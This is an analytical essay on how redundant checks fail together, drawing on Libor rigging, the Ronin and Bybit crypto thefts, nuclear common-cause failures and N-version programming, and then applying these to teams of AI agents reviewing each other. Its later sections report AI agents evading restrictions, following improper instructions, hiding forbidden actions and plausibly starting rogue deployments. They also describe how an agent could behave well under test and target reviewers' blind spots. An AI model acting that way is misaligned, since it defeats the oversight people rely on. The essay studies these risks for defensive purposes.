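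## Libor and multi-signature wallets: rules that outvote or discard dishonest parties

Some financial systems, unlike Wells Fargo, have rules that set how many dishonest participants they can withstand. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was an interest rate that a panel of banks set each day, and its formula ignored the highest and lowest quarters of the rates they submitted. Many cryptocurrency wallets release money only when a quorum of keyholders, say three out of six, has signed. On paper, these rules have an exact tolerance, which can be compared with the number of failures it actually took to defeat them.

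### How Libor discarded the extremes

Each morning, every bank on the Libor panel stated the interest rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. With a panel of 16, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) says that contracts with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on Libor and its euro counterpart, Euribor.

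Suppose the honest submissions would be 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%, each one *basis point* (a hundredth of a percentage point) above the last. The formula discards the four lowest (3.00% to 3.03%) and the four highest (3.12% to 3.15%), and the average of the rest is 3.075%.

Now suppose the four lowest banks all submit 9%. The formula discards these as the four highest, and also discards the lowest four of the 12 honest submissions. That leaves the eight from 3.08% to 3.15%, which average 3.115%. However high the four false rates are, the result can't exceed the highest honest submission. A fifth false submission ends this protection, because the formula discards only four of the five:

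| Banks submitting 9% | Libor | Gain on $10 billion for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.075% | – |
| 1 | 3.085% | $250,000 |
| 2 | 3.095% | $500,000 |
| 3 | 3.105% | $750,000 |
| 4 | 3.115% | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.855% | $19.5 million |

The formula therefore tolerates four liars out of 16, or 25%, in that they can't push the result outside the range of honest submissions. If each bank independently had a 3% chance of lying on a given day, five or more would lie on only about 0.008% of days. But at least one would lie on 39% of days, and a single liar can still move the result enough within the honest range to make money.

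### What one bank could gain

A trader who is due to receive three-month Libor on $10 billion gains $10 billion × 0.0001 × 90/360, or $250,000, from a rise of one basis point. The bank whose honest answer is 3.00% can produce that rise alone by submitting 3.12%. The 3.04% submission then falls out of the average and a 3.12% submission takes its place, so the average rises by (3.12 − 3.04)/8, which is one basis point. A larger lie, such as 9%, would gain nothing more and would be more conspicuous, because another bank on the panel is honestly submitting 3.12%.

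How far a bank can move the rate depends on where its honest submission lies. The bank at 3.15% can't raise Libor, because the formula already discards its submission. A bank can also move the rate further when the banks disagree more. If the honest submissions were five basis points apart, as they might be in a crisis, the lowest bank could move the result by five basis points. If there were only eight banks, spread over about the same range as the original 16, the lowest could move it by two.

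Using the median (the midpoint of the two middle submissions) would raise the number of liars the formula tolerates from four to seven, but in the example the lowest bank could still move the result by one basis point. The median does better when honest answers cluster in the middle. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, used the banks' individual submissions to compare the actual procedure with several alternatives, and found that some alternatives could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

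### Coordination within and between banks

In June 2012 the British bank Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to settle investigations by American and British authorities. The authorities had found that Barclays derivatives traders asked the colleagues who submitted its Libor rates for higher or lower figures to suit the traders' bets. Some traders also sent such requests to people at other banks or passed on requests from them. In December the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. Its traders had also enlisted brokers, who arrange deals between banks, to influence other banks on the panel.

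The brokers could make honest banks submit false rates. Regulators, who fined the brokerage ICAP in 2013, found that one of its brokers sent banks a daily list of suggested rates for yen Libor and sometimes skewed it to help a UBS trader. Any bank that copied from the list could submit a false rate without knowing it.

By 2015 authorities had penalised at least six banks that had served on the 16-member dollar panel, more than the four the formula could tolerate: Barclays, UBS, Royal Bank of Scotland, Rabobank, Lloyds and Deutsche Bank. However, not all the cases concerned the dollar rate, and the banks did not all misbehave on the same days or in the same direction. A trader who wanted a higher rate might have been working against one elsewhere who wanted a lower rate.

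During the financial crisis, every bank on the panel had the same reason to understate its rate. Submissions were made public, and a high one suggested that other banks thought that bank was a risky borrower. Regulators found that Barclays lowered its submissions to avoid looking weak. If all 16 banks understate their rates by ten basis points, Libor falls by ten basis points, and the formula has no outliers to discard.

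The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) describes research showing that entire subsets of the major banks could have taken part in a cartel. Researchers had commonly thought that a large group of panel banks could not sustain one because their interests in the rate differed. According to the research, the rates remained vulnerable even after reform. It doesn't establish how many banks actually colluded.

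Even afterwards, it is hard to prove that a particular submission was false, because the banks were answering a hypothetical question. A bank with several defensible answers could choose the most profitable one. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not shown that the bank would have been unable to borrow at the rates it submitted.

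### Replacing opinions with transactions

The dollar panel made its last submissions in June 2023. The main replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by American government debt. These loans exceed $1 trillion a day. Sterling contracts now mostly use SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from actual overnight deposits. SONIA still discards the top and bottom quarters, but measured by transaction value instead of the number of banks.

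To influence these rates, a bank has to borrow or lend large sums at the wrong price. It also gains less from manipulating each day's rate, because a three-month payment now usually depends on about 90 daily rates instead of one. On $10 billion, moving one day's rate by one basis point is worth about $2,800, compared with $250,000 under Libor.

Using transaction data doesn't fully prevent collusion. Two banks could trade with each other at a false price and reverse the loss in a second deal, which would matter most in a market with few other trades. *Manipulation of reference interest rates* (2013), from the German financial regulator BaFin, reports that, on the advice of European authorities, Euribor would continue only for the most common loan lengths.

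An AI workforce could make a similar change by asking reviewers for evidence instead of opinions. A reviewer that scores a program 8 out of 10 can skew the score without anyone being able to prove it wrong, but if it submits a failing test, the others can run the test themselves.

### Ronin: five signatures from one company's systems

A cryptocurrency payment needs a digital signature, which anyone with the right private key can produce. A *multi-signature wallet* is a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it only when enough keyholders have signed. A *bridge*, which moves tokens from one blockchain (a shared transaction record) to another, often uses the same kind of rule.

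The Ronin bridge served players of the online game Axie Infinity. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the bridge had nine *validators*, the computers that approve transfers, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, had chosen five because some validators lagged behind the others, and a higher threshold could have delayed withdrawals.

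Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the company also gained access to the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked for help from Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022, attackers who had got into Sky Mavis's systems obtained all five signatures and took 173,600 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth more than $500 million.

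The *nominal quorum*, the number of signatures the rule required, was five out of nine. The *effective quorum*, the smallest number of separate failures that could produce those signatures, was two because Sky Mavis held four keys, and the leftover permission reduced it to one. Someone reading the rule would have seen only the nominal quorum.

Ronin learned of the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, which would have required the same attackers to obtain three more. But any two validators could then stop all withdrawals by going offline, so Sky Mavis, which ran four, could do so alone. Ronin also announced plans for 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100, but adding validators raises the effective quorum only if separate organisations run them.

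### Bybit: honest signers and one false display

In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. It was the largest known cryptocurrency theft until the October 2026 breach of the exchange Binance, which *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists* (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026) puts at $6.3 billion.

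*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that Bybit's wallet needed at least three signatures. Three of six signers approved the transaction, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). All three relied on a display from one outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and the attackers had altered that display. Unlike the traders who manipulated Libor, the signers were not trying to cheat anyone.

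The October 2025 report of the MSMT, a group of eleven countries that monitors sanctions on North Korea, confirms this account. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's co-founder Ben Zhou wrote on the day of the theft that all the signers had seen the correct address on screen (Kitco News, *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers*, 2025).

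The quorum protected Bybit against one or two dishonest employees but not against a false display, so the effective quorum was one. Requiring all six signatures would not have helped, since the other three signers would presumably have seen the same false display. At Ronin, by contrast, a higher threshold would have forced the attackers to find signatures outside Sky Mavis.

Each signer would normally use a separate *hardware wallet*, a small device that holds the key. Curvegrid found that basic models could not show a transaction's important details in readable form, so they did not give signers a useful second view of it. Other customers of the supplier would not have noticed a problem, because the false display appeared only for Bybit's wallet.

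The supplier and Bybit agree that the compromise occurred at the supplier. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that the attack came through a compromised developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, and that outside reviewers had found no vulnerability in the wallet's program. The program had correctly counted three valid signatures. Bybit (2025) said that two forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems.

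Bybit could still have taken precautions. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) faults it for not doing enough to independently verify what its signers were approving. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests simulating a transaction before signing it, checking the raw data instead of the display, and delaying large withdrawals.

A simple calculation suggests that a second source of information would have helped more than extra signers. Suppose each signer has an independent 20% chance of checking a transaction with a separate tool, and anyone who does so spots the fraud and raises the alarm. Three signers then catch the fraud 49% of the time, and six catch it 74% of the time. A single signer whose job is to use the separate tool, and who does so 90% of the time, catches it more often than all six together.

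Reviewers of an AI agent's work can share a source of information in the same way. If they all read the agent's own account of what it did, a false account can deceive them all, even if they run on different models.

WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million in July 2024 even though it had split its quorum between two organisations. The MSMT reports that a transfer needed three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal, its custody provider. An investigation found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that the signers approved something other than what they saw. If so, a nominal quorum of four, split between two organisations, may again have had an effective quorum of one. The two companies have disputed who was responsible.

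### Counting independent approvers

Counting separate failures leaves out how likely they are. Suppose that each organisation or display has an independent 3% chance of being compromised, and let P be the resulting chance that a harmful transaction gets through. The number of independent approvers that would give the same protection, if all of them had to sign, is the k for which 0.03^k = P, or

k = ln P / ln 0.03.

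| Arrangement | Nominal quorum | Effective quorum | P | Equivalent approvers (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, if nine organisations each held one key | 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.0003% | 3.6 |
| Ronin, with four keys at Sky Mavis | 5 of 9 | 2 | 0.42% | 1.6 |
| Ronin, with the leftover permission as well | 5 of 9 | 1 | 3% | 1.0 |
| Bybit, if six signers had separate displays | 3 of 6 | 3 | 0.05% | 2.2 |
| Bybit, with one shared display | 3 of 6 | 1 | 3% | 1.0 |

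The second row assumes that five separate organisations held Ronin's other five keys. An attacker then needs Sky Mavis and any one of the five, so P is about 0.03 × (1 − 0.97^5).

Even nine fully independent keyholders are worth only 3.6 approvers, because an attacker can use any of the 126 possible groups of five. Two people are also worth 1.6, the figure in the second row, if p is 3% and the correlation ρ between them is 0.1.

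*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) examines 72 attacks on bridges between June 2021 and July 2026 that caused $3.52 billion in losses. In 11 of them, including Ronin, attackers obtained enough keys to meet the quorum and stole $1.1 billion. In another seven, which cost $318 million, attackers gave the signers false information about what had happened on another blockchain. KelpDAO lost $292 million of that in April 2026 through a bridge that relied on a single verifier. Including the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit, which was not a bridge, would bring the losses from deceived signers to about $1.8 billion, more than the $1.1 billion lost when attackers obtained the keys.

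The researchers propose a test of whether a bridge's signers are independent. They ask whether the signers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other blockchain, and score the bridge by the worst of the four. "Distinct addresses do not establish independence," they write. If they can't identify the signers, they give the bridge a low score instead of assuming independence.

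Some of these connections can't be seen from outside. Of the 29 attacks that exploited a bridge's setup rather than a bug in its code, eight involved weaknesses that did not appear in blockchain records. In two of these, one operator kept the signing keys in one place. Finding a bridge's effective quorum may therefore require evidence from the people who run it, even though its nominal quorum is public.

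### Limiting what a false quorum can do

A *rate limit* caps the amount that can leave in a given period, even with valid signatures. Ahmadvand and colleagues express the largest possible loss as

loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ},

where V is the value at risk, C₀ is the amount available immediately, r is the rate at which the allowance refills, and Δ is the time before someone stops the withdrawals. If C₀ is $1 million, r is $1 million a day and defenders react within an hour, the loss is at most $1.04 million. Neither p nor ρ appears in the formula, so the limit works even if every signer is bad.

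The one-hour reaction time is optimistic for Ronin, which took six days. Over six days, the same limit would have allowed a maximum loss of $7 million, still a small fraction of what Ronin lost. But the limit would also have delayed honest users. The customer who wanted to withdraw 5,000 ether, worth about $15 million, would have waited about two weeks even if nobody else was withdrawing. A looser limit of 5% of the bridge's funds a day, which earns the researchers' top score, would have let the thieves take up to 30% in six days.

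Bybit's signers unknowingly gave the attackers control of the wallet itself, so they could have removed any limit written into it. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore also recommend a delay on changes to the rules, and give 48 hours their top score. In four of the seven bridge attacks whose timing they could establish, the theft followed such a change within an hour. A delay gives someone outside the quorum time to examine and cancel the change, if they don't rely on the same display as the signers.

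## Backup machinery and independently written software: how often duplicates fail together

Bybit's signers all failed at once because they relied on the same display. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several duplicated parts fail. Nuclear power stations have recorded such failures for decades, so there is better data on how often pumps and valves fail together than on how often bankers or missile crews do. Researchers have also measured how often programs fail together when different people, or more recently different AI models, write them to the same specification.

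### Cold generators and worn breakers

Reactors have spare pumps, valves and generators so that the loss of one does not cause an accident. Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, pointed out that engineers calculated reliability by assuming that failures were random and independent. He thought this assumption simplistic but very useful, partly because it had led designers to keep duplicates physically apart.

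Rubel, who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, collected cases in which duplicates had failed together. In one, three emergency generators could not take up their load because the engine room was too cold and their speed governors responded sluggishly. Extreme cold can also cut off a plant's outside power, so the generators were most likely to fail when the plant needed them. Rubel reasoned that a shared weakness can cause an accident only if it goes uncorrected until an emergency and the emergency triggers it.

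At the Salem plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers were supposed to shut down the reactor automatically, and either could do so alone. On 22 February 1983 both failed to open, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysis *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators concentrated on why the operator had acted and did not discover that both breakers had failed. Three days later both failed again, and the manual shutdown came after about 30 seconds.

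The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of a relay in each breaker. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) records two earlier times when one Salem breaker failed to open because its relay stuck. Each of those failures was also evidence about the other breaker, which had the same design and maintenance.

### The beta-factor model and its floor

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable every duplicate at once, and that the rest strike each part independently. If each of n parts fails with probability q when the plant needs it, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

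βq + [(1 − β)q]^n.

Suppose a plant has three backups that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. If β is 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, and the second is less than one in a billion. Joint failure is therefore about 50,000 times as likely as it would be if the backups failed independently.

Adding more backups shrinks only the second term. The chance that every part fails never falls below βq, so duplication can reduce the chance of failure by a factor of at most 1/β compared with a single part. With β at 5%, that factor is 20, and adding a second part achieves nearly all of it. Halving β halves the minimum chance of failure.

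For a pair of parts that rarely fail, β is almost equal to the correlation ρ. The same floor would apply to reviewers of AI agents' work. If 3% of instances are untrustworthy and β is 5%, an author and a single reviewer are both untrustworthy about 0.23% of the time. Even with a hundred reviewers, the chance that the author and every reviewer are untrustworthy cannot fall below 0.15%.

### Estimates from American reactors

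A shared cause often disables some duplicates but not all, so the beta-factor model is too pessimistic for larger groups. American analysts mostly use the *alpha-factor model*, which estimates the share of failure events that disable exactly one part, exactly two, and so on. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives generic figures based on experience from 1997 to 2015. In groups of two, a shared cause disabled both parts in about 2% of failure events. It disabled all three parts in 0.5% of events in groups of three, and all four in 0.25% of events in groups of four.

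These shares can be turned into chances of total failure. If each of m parts fails with probability q, the group has roughly mq failure events per demand. If a share α of those events disable the whole group, the chance of losing every part is about mqα. The table assumes that each backup fails once in 1,000 demands and that the plant calls on all of them together:

| Backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, β = 5% | All fail, generic American estimates |
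|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

On these estimates, a third backup cuts the chance of total failure by a factor of about three, and a fourth cuts it by only about another 30%. If failures were independent, each of these backups would cut it by a factor of a thousand.

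The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory compile the data from an industry failure database and from the event reports that plants file with the regulator. An event counts as a common-cause failure if at least two parts of the same system fail or deteriorate from a shared cause, close enough in time that the system might not do its job. The cause can be, for example, a design error, poor maintenance or the weather, but not a failure of equipment other than the parts being counted. Analysts give partial weight to doubtful cases. Three pumps that deteriorated without failing might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

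The estimates vary with the equipment. For a pair of motor-driven pumps that should start on demand, the shared fraction is about 1%. For a pair of travelling screens clogged by extreme environmental conditions, it is 15%. These screens filter debris from a plant's cooling water, and two in the same river are exposed to the same weed and ice, however well they are built.

Common-cause failures have also become rare. Plants recorded about 33 a year between 1997 and 2001 but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Having so few makes the estimates less certain. The figure for pumps is based on four common-cause failures and about 340 independent ones, so it depends partly on the generic average that analysts start from. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that analysts may need a new method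 if common-cause failures become any rarer.

### Different designs, separation and staggered tests

Engineers try to lower β by giving duplicates less in common, for example by using different designs. Operators could still shut Salem down by hand because, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, the manual signal triggered a different device in the same breakers. The NRC then required reactors from two manufacturers to trigger this second device automatically as well. The second device protects against a worn relay, but presumably not against a fault that jams the breaker itself.

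Separation protects duplicates from fires, floods and other local damage. In 1975, staff checking for leaks with a flame started a fire in a cable tray at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and backup equipment had to cool the reactor. Rubel listed poor separation of the cables among the causes. Moving the cables apart would not protect against a design error they all shared.

Staggered testing means testing duplicates at different times. Suppose staff test each of two pumps every four weeks, and a shared fault can appear at any time. If they test both pumps on the same day, the fault stays hidden for two weeks on average. If they alternate between the pumps, testing one every two weeks, they find the fault after one week on average, provided they check the other pump as soon as one fails its test. Staggering also makes a technician less likely to make the same mistake on both pumps. But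 tests in mild weather, even staggered ones, would not have revealed the generators' trouble with the cold.

How much each remedy achieves is uncertain. Ma and Kvarfordt report which defence analysts associated with each recorded failure. Maintenance was the most common, and for failures that disabled a whole group, monitoring and more varied equipment came next. These judgements concern failures that happened, so they cannot show how many each defence prevented. The generic shared fraction for a pair fell from about 4% in data for 1991–2005 to 2% in data for 1997–2015, but this doesn't show which remedy was responsible. Ma and colleagues describe plans to measure how often equipment at neighbouring reactors fails together, which would give more direct evidence about separation. Many analysts believe this happens less often than within one reactor.

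### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A software fault is a design error, so running two copies of a program gives no protection against it. *N-version programming* tries to protect against such faults by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

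Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

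Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed every one of those tests too. Independent failures would have produced less than one joint failure on average. The pair's ρ is about 0.59. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay in a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

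Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They recommended against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. They acknowledged that they had tested only one problem and that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines). Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the study.

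### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee's model, published in 1985, explains such failures: some inputs are hard for every programmer, just as one cue can trigger every copy of a misaligned model. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a given input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

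P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, but each program independently has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 1%. Then each program's overall failure rate p is 0.1%, and two programs both fail on 0.01% of inputs, which is a hundred times p² and equivalent to a correlation ρ of about 0.1. A third program still helps, since all three fail on only 0.001% of inputs. Adding more programs keeps reducing the joint failure rate toward zero unless there are inputs that every programmer's program gets wrong, in which case the rate can't fall below the share of such inputs.

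Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs deliberately written using different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the hard inputs are mostly different, the covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs would in theory fail together less often than independent ones. But two teams using different methods may still find the same inputs hard.

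Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. For example, to be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, testers would need about three billion representative tests without a joint failure. Others, such as Hatton, have argued that several versions of a program can be worth having even if their failures are not independent, because the realistic alternative is a single version.

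### Repeating the experiment with AI models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same specification. The study used 23 AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, through five coding tools, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

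Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed.

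Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419, because voting eliminated mistakes that only one program made but not the one that many programs shared.

A simple explanation that fits the results is that 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) had a fault that made them fail on the same 419 tests. A group of three fails on those tests if at least two of its members have the fault, as in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups (31%). Voting in threes therefore gave little protection against this fault. A vote of all 48 would have been right every time, because 27 of them, a majority, never failed. A large vote can overcome a shared fault, but only if most of the voters don't have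 it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. After they discarded programs that failed basic checks, 88% of the rest were correct, meaning they passed every test. Majority votes of three programs raised this to 90%, and votes of five to 91%, which was less than half the gain they calculated for independent programs. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Varying the instructions made little difference.

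The calculation assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally difficult, so the shortfall includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The study also left out the largest models of its time. Even so, its results are a practical reason to doubt voting, because no combination of models did better than the best single model, which was correct 98% of the time. Adding weaker models to a vote with a strong one can make the result worse.

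### Accidental and deliberate failure

All these measurements concern accidental failures, but an untrustworthy agent may cause failures deliberately. Regular testing finds a worn breaker because the fault that would make it stick in an emergency will probably make it stick in a test too. An AI agent that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. A broken spare pump is usually just useless, but an untrustworthy agent could do active harm, as Sagan's extra guard could if he were a traitor who let the attackers in.

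Rare weaknesses are also much more dangerous when an agent can choose when to exploit them. The 419 tests that exposed the circle mistake were 0.04% of the total, so a group with two faulty programs would fail about once in 2,400 random inputs. Someone who knew about the mistake could supply such an input every time. An agent that knew what its reviewers tended to miss could save its sabotage for those tasks. Estimates of β from ordinary errors are therefore probably too low for deliberate sabotage.

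## Copies of one language model: how often they misbehave, and how often together

AI companies use thousands of agents for their own coding and research, and some now publish counts of how often those agents misbehave. These counts give a rough value for p, the untrustworthy fraction, in ordinary work. There is less evidence about ρ, which depends on whether two agents misbehave on the same tasks. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but for misconduct they have mostly published rates for one model at a time.

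### Misconduct in ordinary work

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents across tens of millions of trajectories (each the record of one agent's work on a task). The monitoring produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. At most about one trajectory in 10,000 therefore led to a moderate alert.

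The true value of p could be lower or higher than 0.01%. It could be lower because tests produced many of the alerts, others may have been false alarms, and an agent that oversteps to finish its user's task might never sabotage a task. It could be higher because monitoring counts only the misconduct it detects, and most coding tasks give an agent little to gain by misbehaving, so even a misaligned agent may have a clean record. The definition of p also includes agents that would approve another agent's misconduct, which alerts about individual coding agents don't measure.

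OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later, more controlled comparison. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, each redo the last step in a simulation. It flagged an action at "severity 3" if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at that level or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). At Astra's rate, 10,000 agents doing one such task each would produce about six such flags. Milder flags were far more common, at 19.46% for Sol and 13.62% for Astra.

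Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With zero cases in 54,218 tasks, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 18,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one such action in 10,000 tasks would be 42%. The one-in-18,000 limit also assumes that OpenAI would have recognised every case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so Astra's lower count may partly reflect undetected misconduct.

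A model that hides its misbehaviour is more like a malicious insider than one that misbehaves openly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of that model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

The rates also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, both in simulation and in real internal use. The rate rose with that release and fell with the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused internal access to it after it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests, designed for models that work for shorter periods, had missed.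 It restored limited access after adding new tests and safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they did not have the means to make one highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

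METR's conclusion is about what the agents could have done, so it gives no value for p. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) does include evidence about motive. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The published evidence may be somewhat more favourable than the full evidence, because each company could redact its non-public information and could have left the exercise without any announcement.

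### The same model in different settings

OpenAI also tested Sol and Astra in situations designed to provoke misconduct. In one test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added a way to cheat by attacking a system outside the assignment. In another, an access error or a policy warning blocked the obvious way to do an office task, and the agent was supposed to respect the block. In a third, the agent had access to a message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information.

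| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internal coding tasks, severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Adversarial workplace tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| The same workplace tasks without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |
| Attacked the planted system during a hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
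| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |

Sol misbehaved about 400 times as often on the hacking problems as in the simulated coding tasks. These tests were meant to be difficult, and OpenAI ran some of them without its usual safeguards, so they don't estimate how often Sol misbehaves in everyday use. But they show that p depends strongly on the mix of tasks. A batch of nearly impossible problems could raise the untrustworthy fraction of a Sol workforce from about 0.1% to over 50%.

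Astra did much better, but a rate of zero in one test is weak evidence about other situations, as OpenAI warns. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so expressed suspicion of a test does not seem to explain the difference.

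### From uneven rates to correlation

Such large differences between settings make copies of one model likely to misbehave together. Suppose that a share c of tasks tempts the model, that each copy then misbehaves with probability θ, and that no copy misbehaves on any other task. The overall rate p is cθ. Two copies facing the same task both misbehave on a share cθ² of tasks, so the correlation between them is

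ρ = (cθ² − c²θ²) / [cθ(1 − cθ)] = θ(1 − c) / (1 − cθ).

If tempting tasks are rare, c is close to zero, and the correlation between copies, ρ, is close to θ, the chance that a copy misbehaves when tempted. This holds however rare the tempting tasks are.

Sol's serious flags in the coding simulation show that p is a poor guide to how often copies misbehave together. If all of the flags came from situations in which Sol misbehaves 55.4% of the time, such situations would make up about one task in 410, and ρ would be about 0.55. If every task instead carried the same 0.135% risk, ρ would be zero, but OpenAI would still have seen about 73 flags.

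Developers could measure how often copies of a model misbehave together by running it twice on the same tasks and counting the tasks flagged both times. OpenAI's simulation already allows a similar comparison between two successive models, Sol and Astra, which worked on the same 54,218 tasks. If their flags were independent, the expected number of tasks with serious flags for both would be 0.05, so there would almost certainly be none. Ten such tasks would imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.2.

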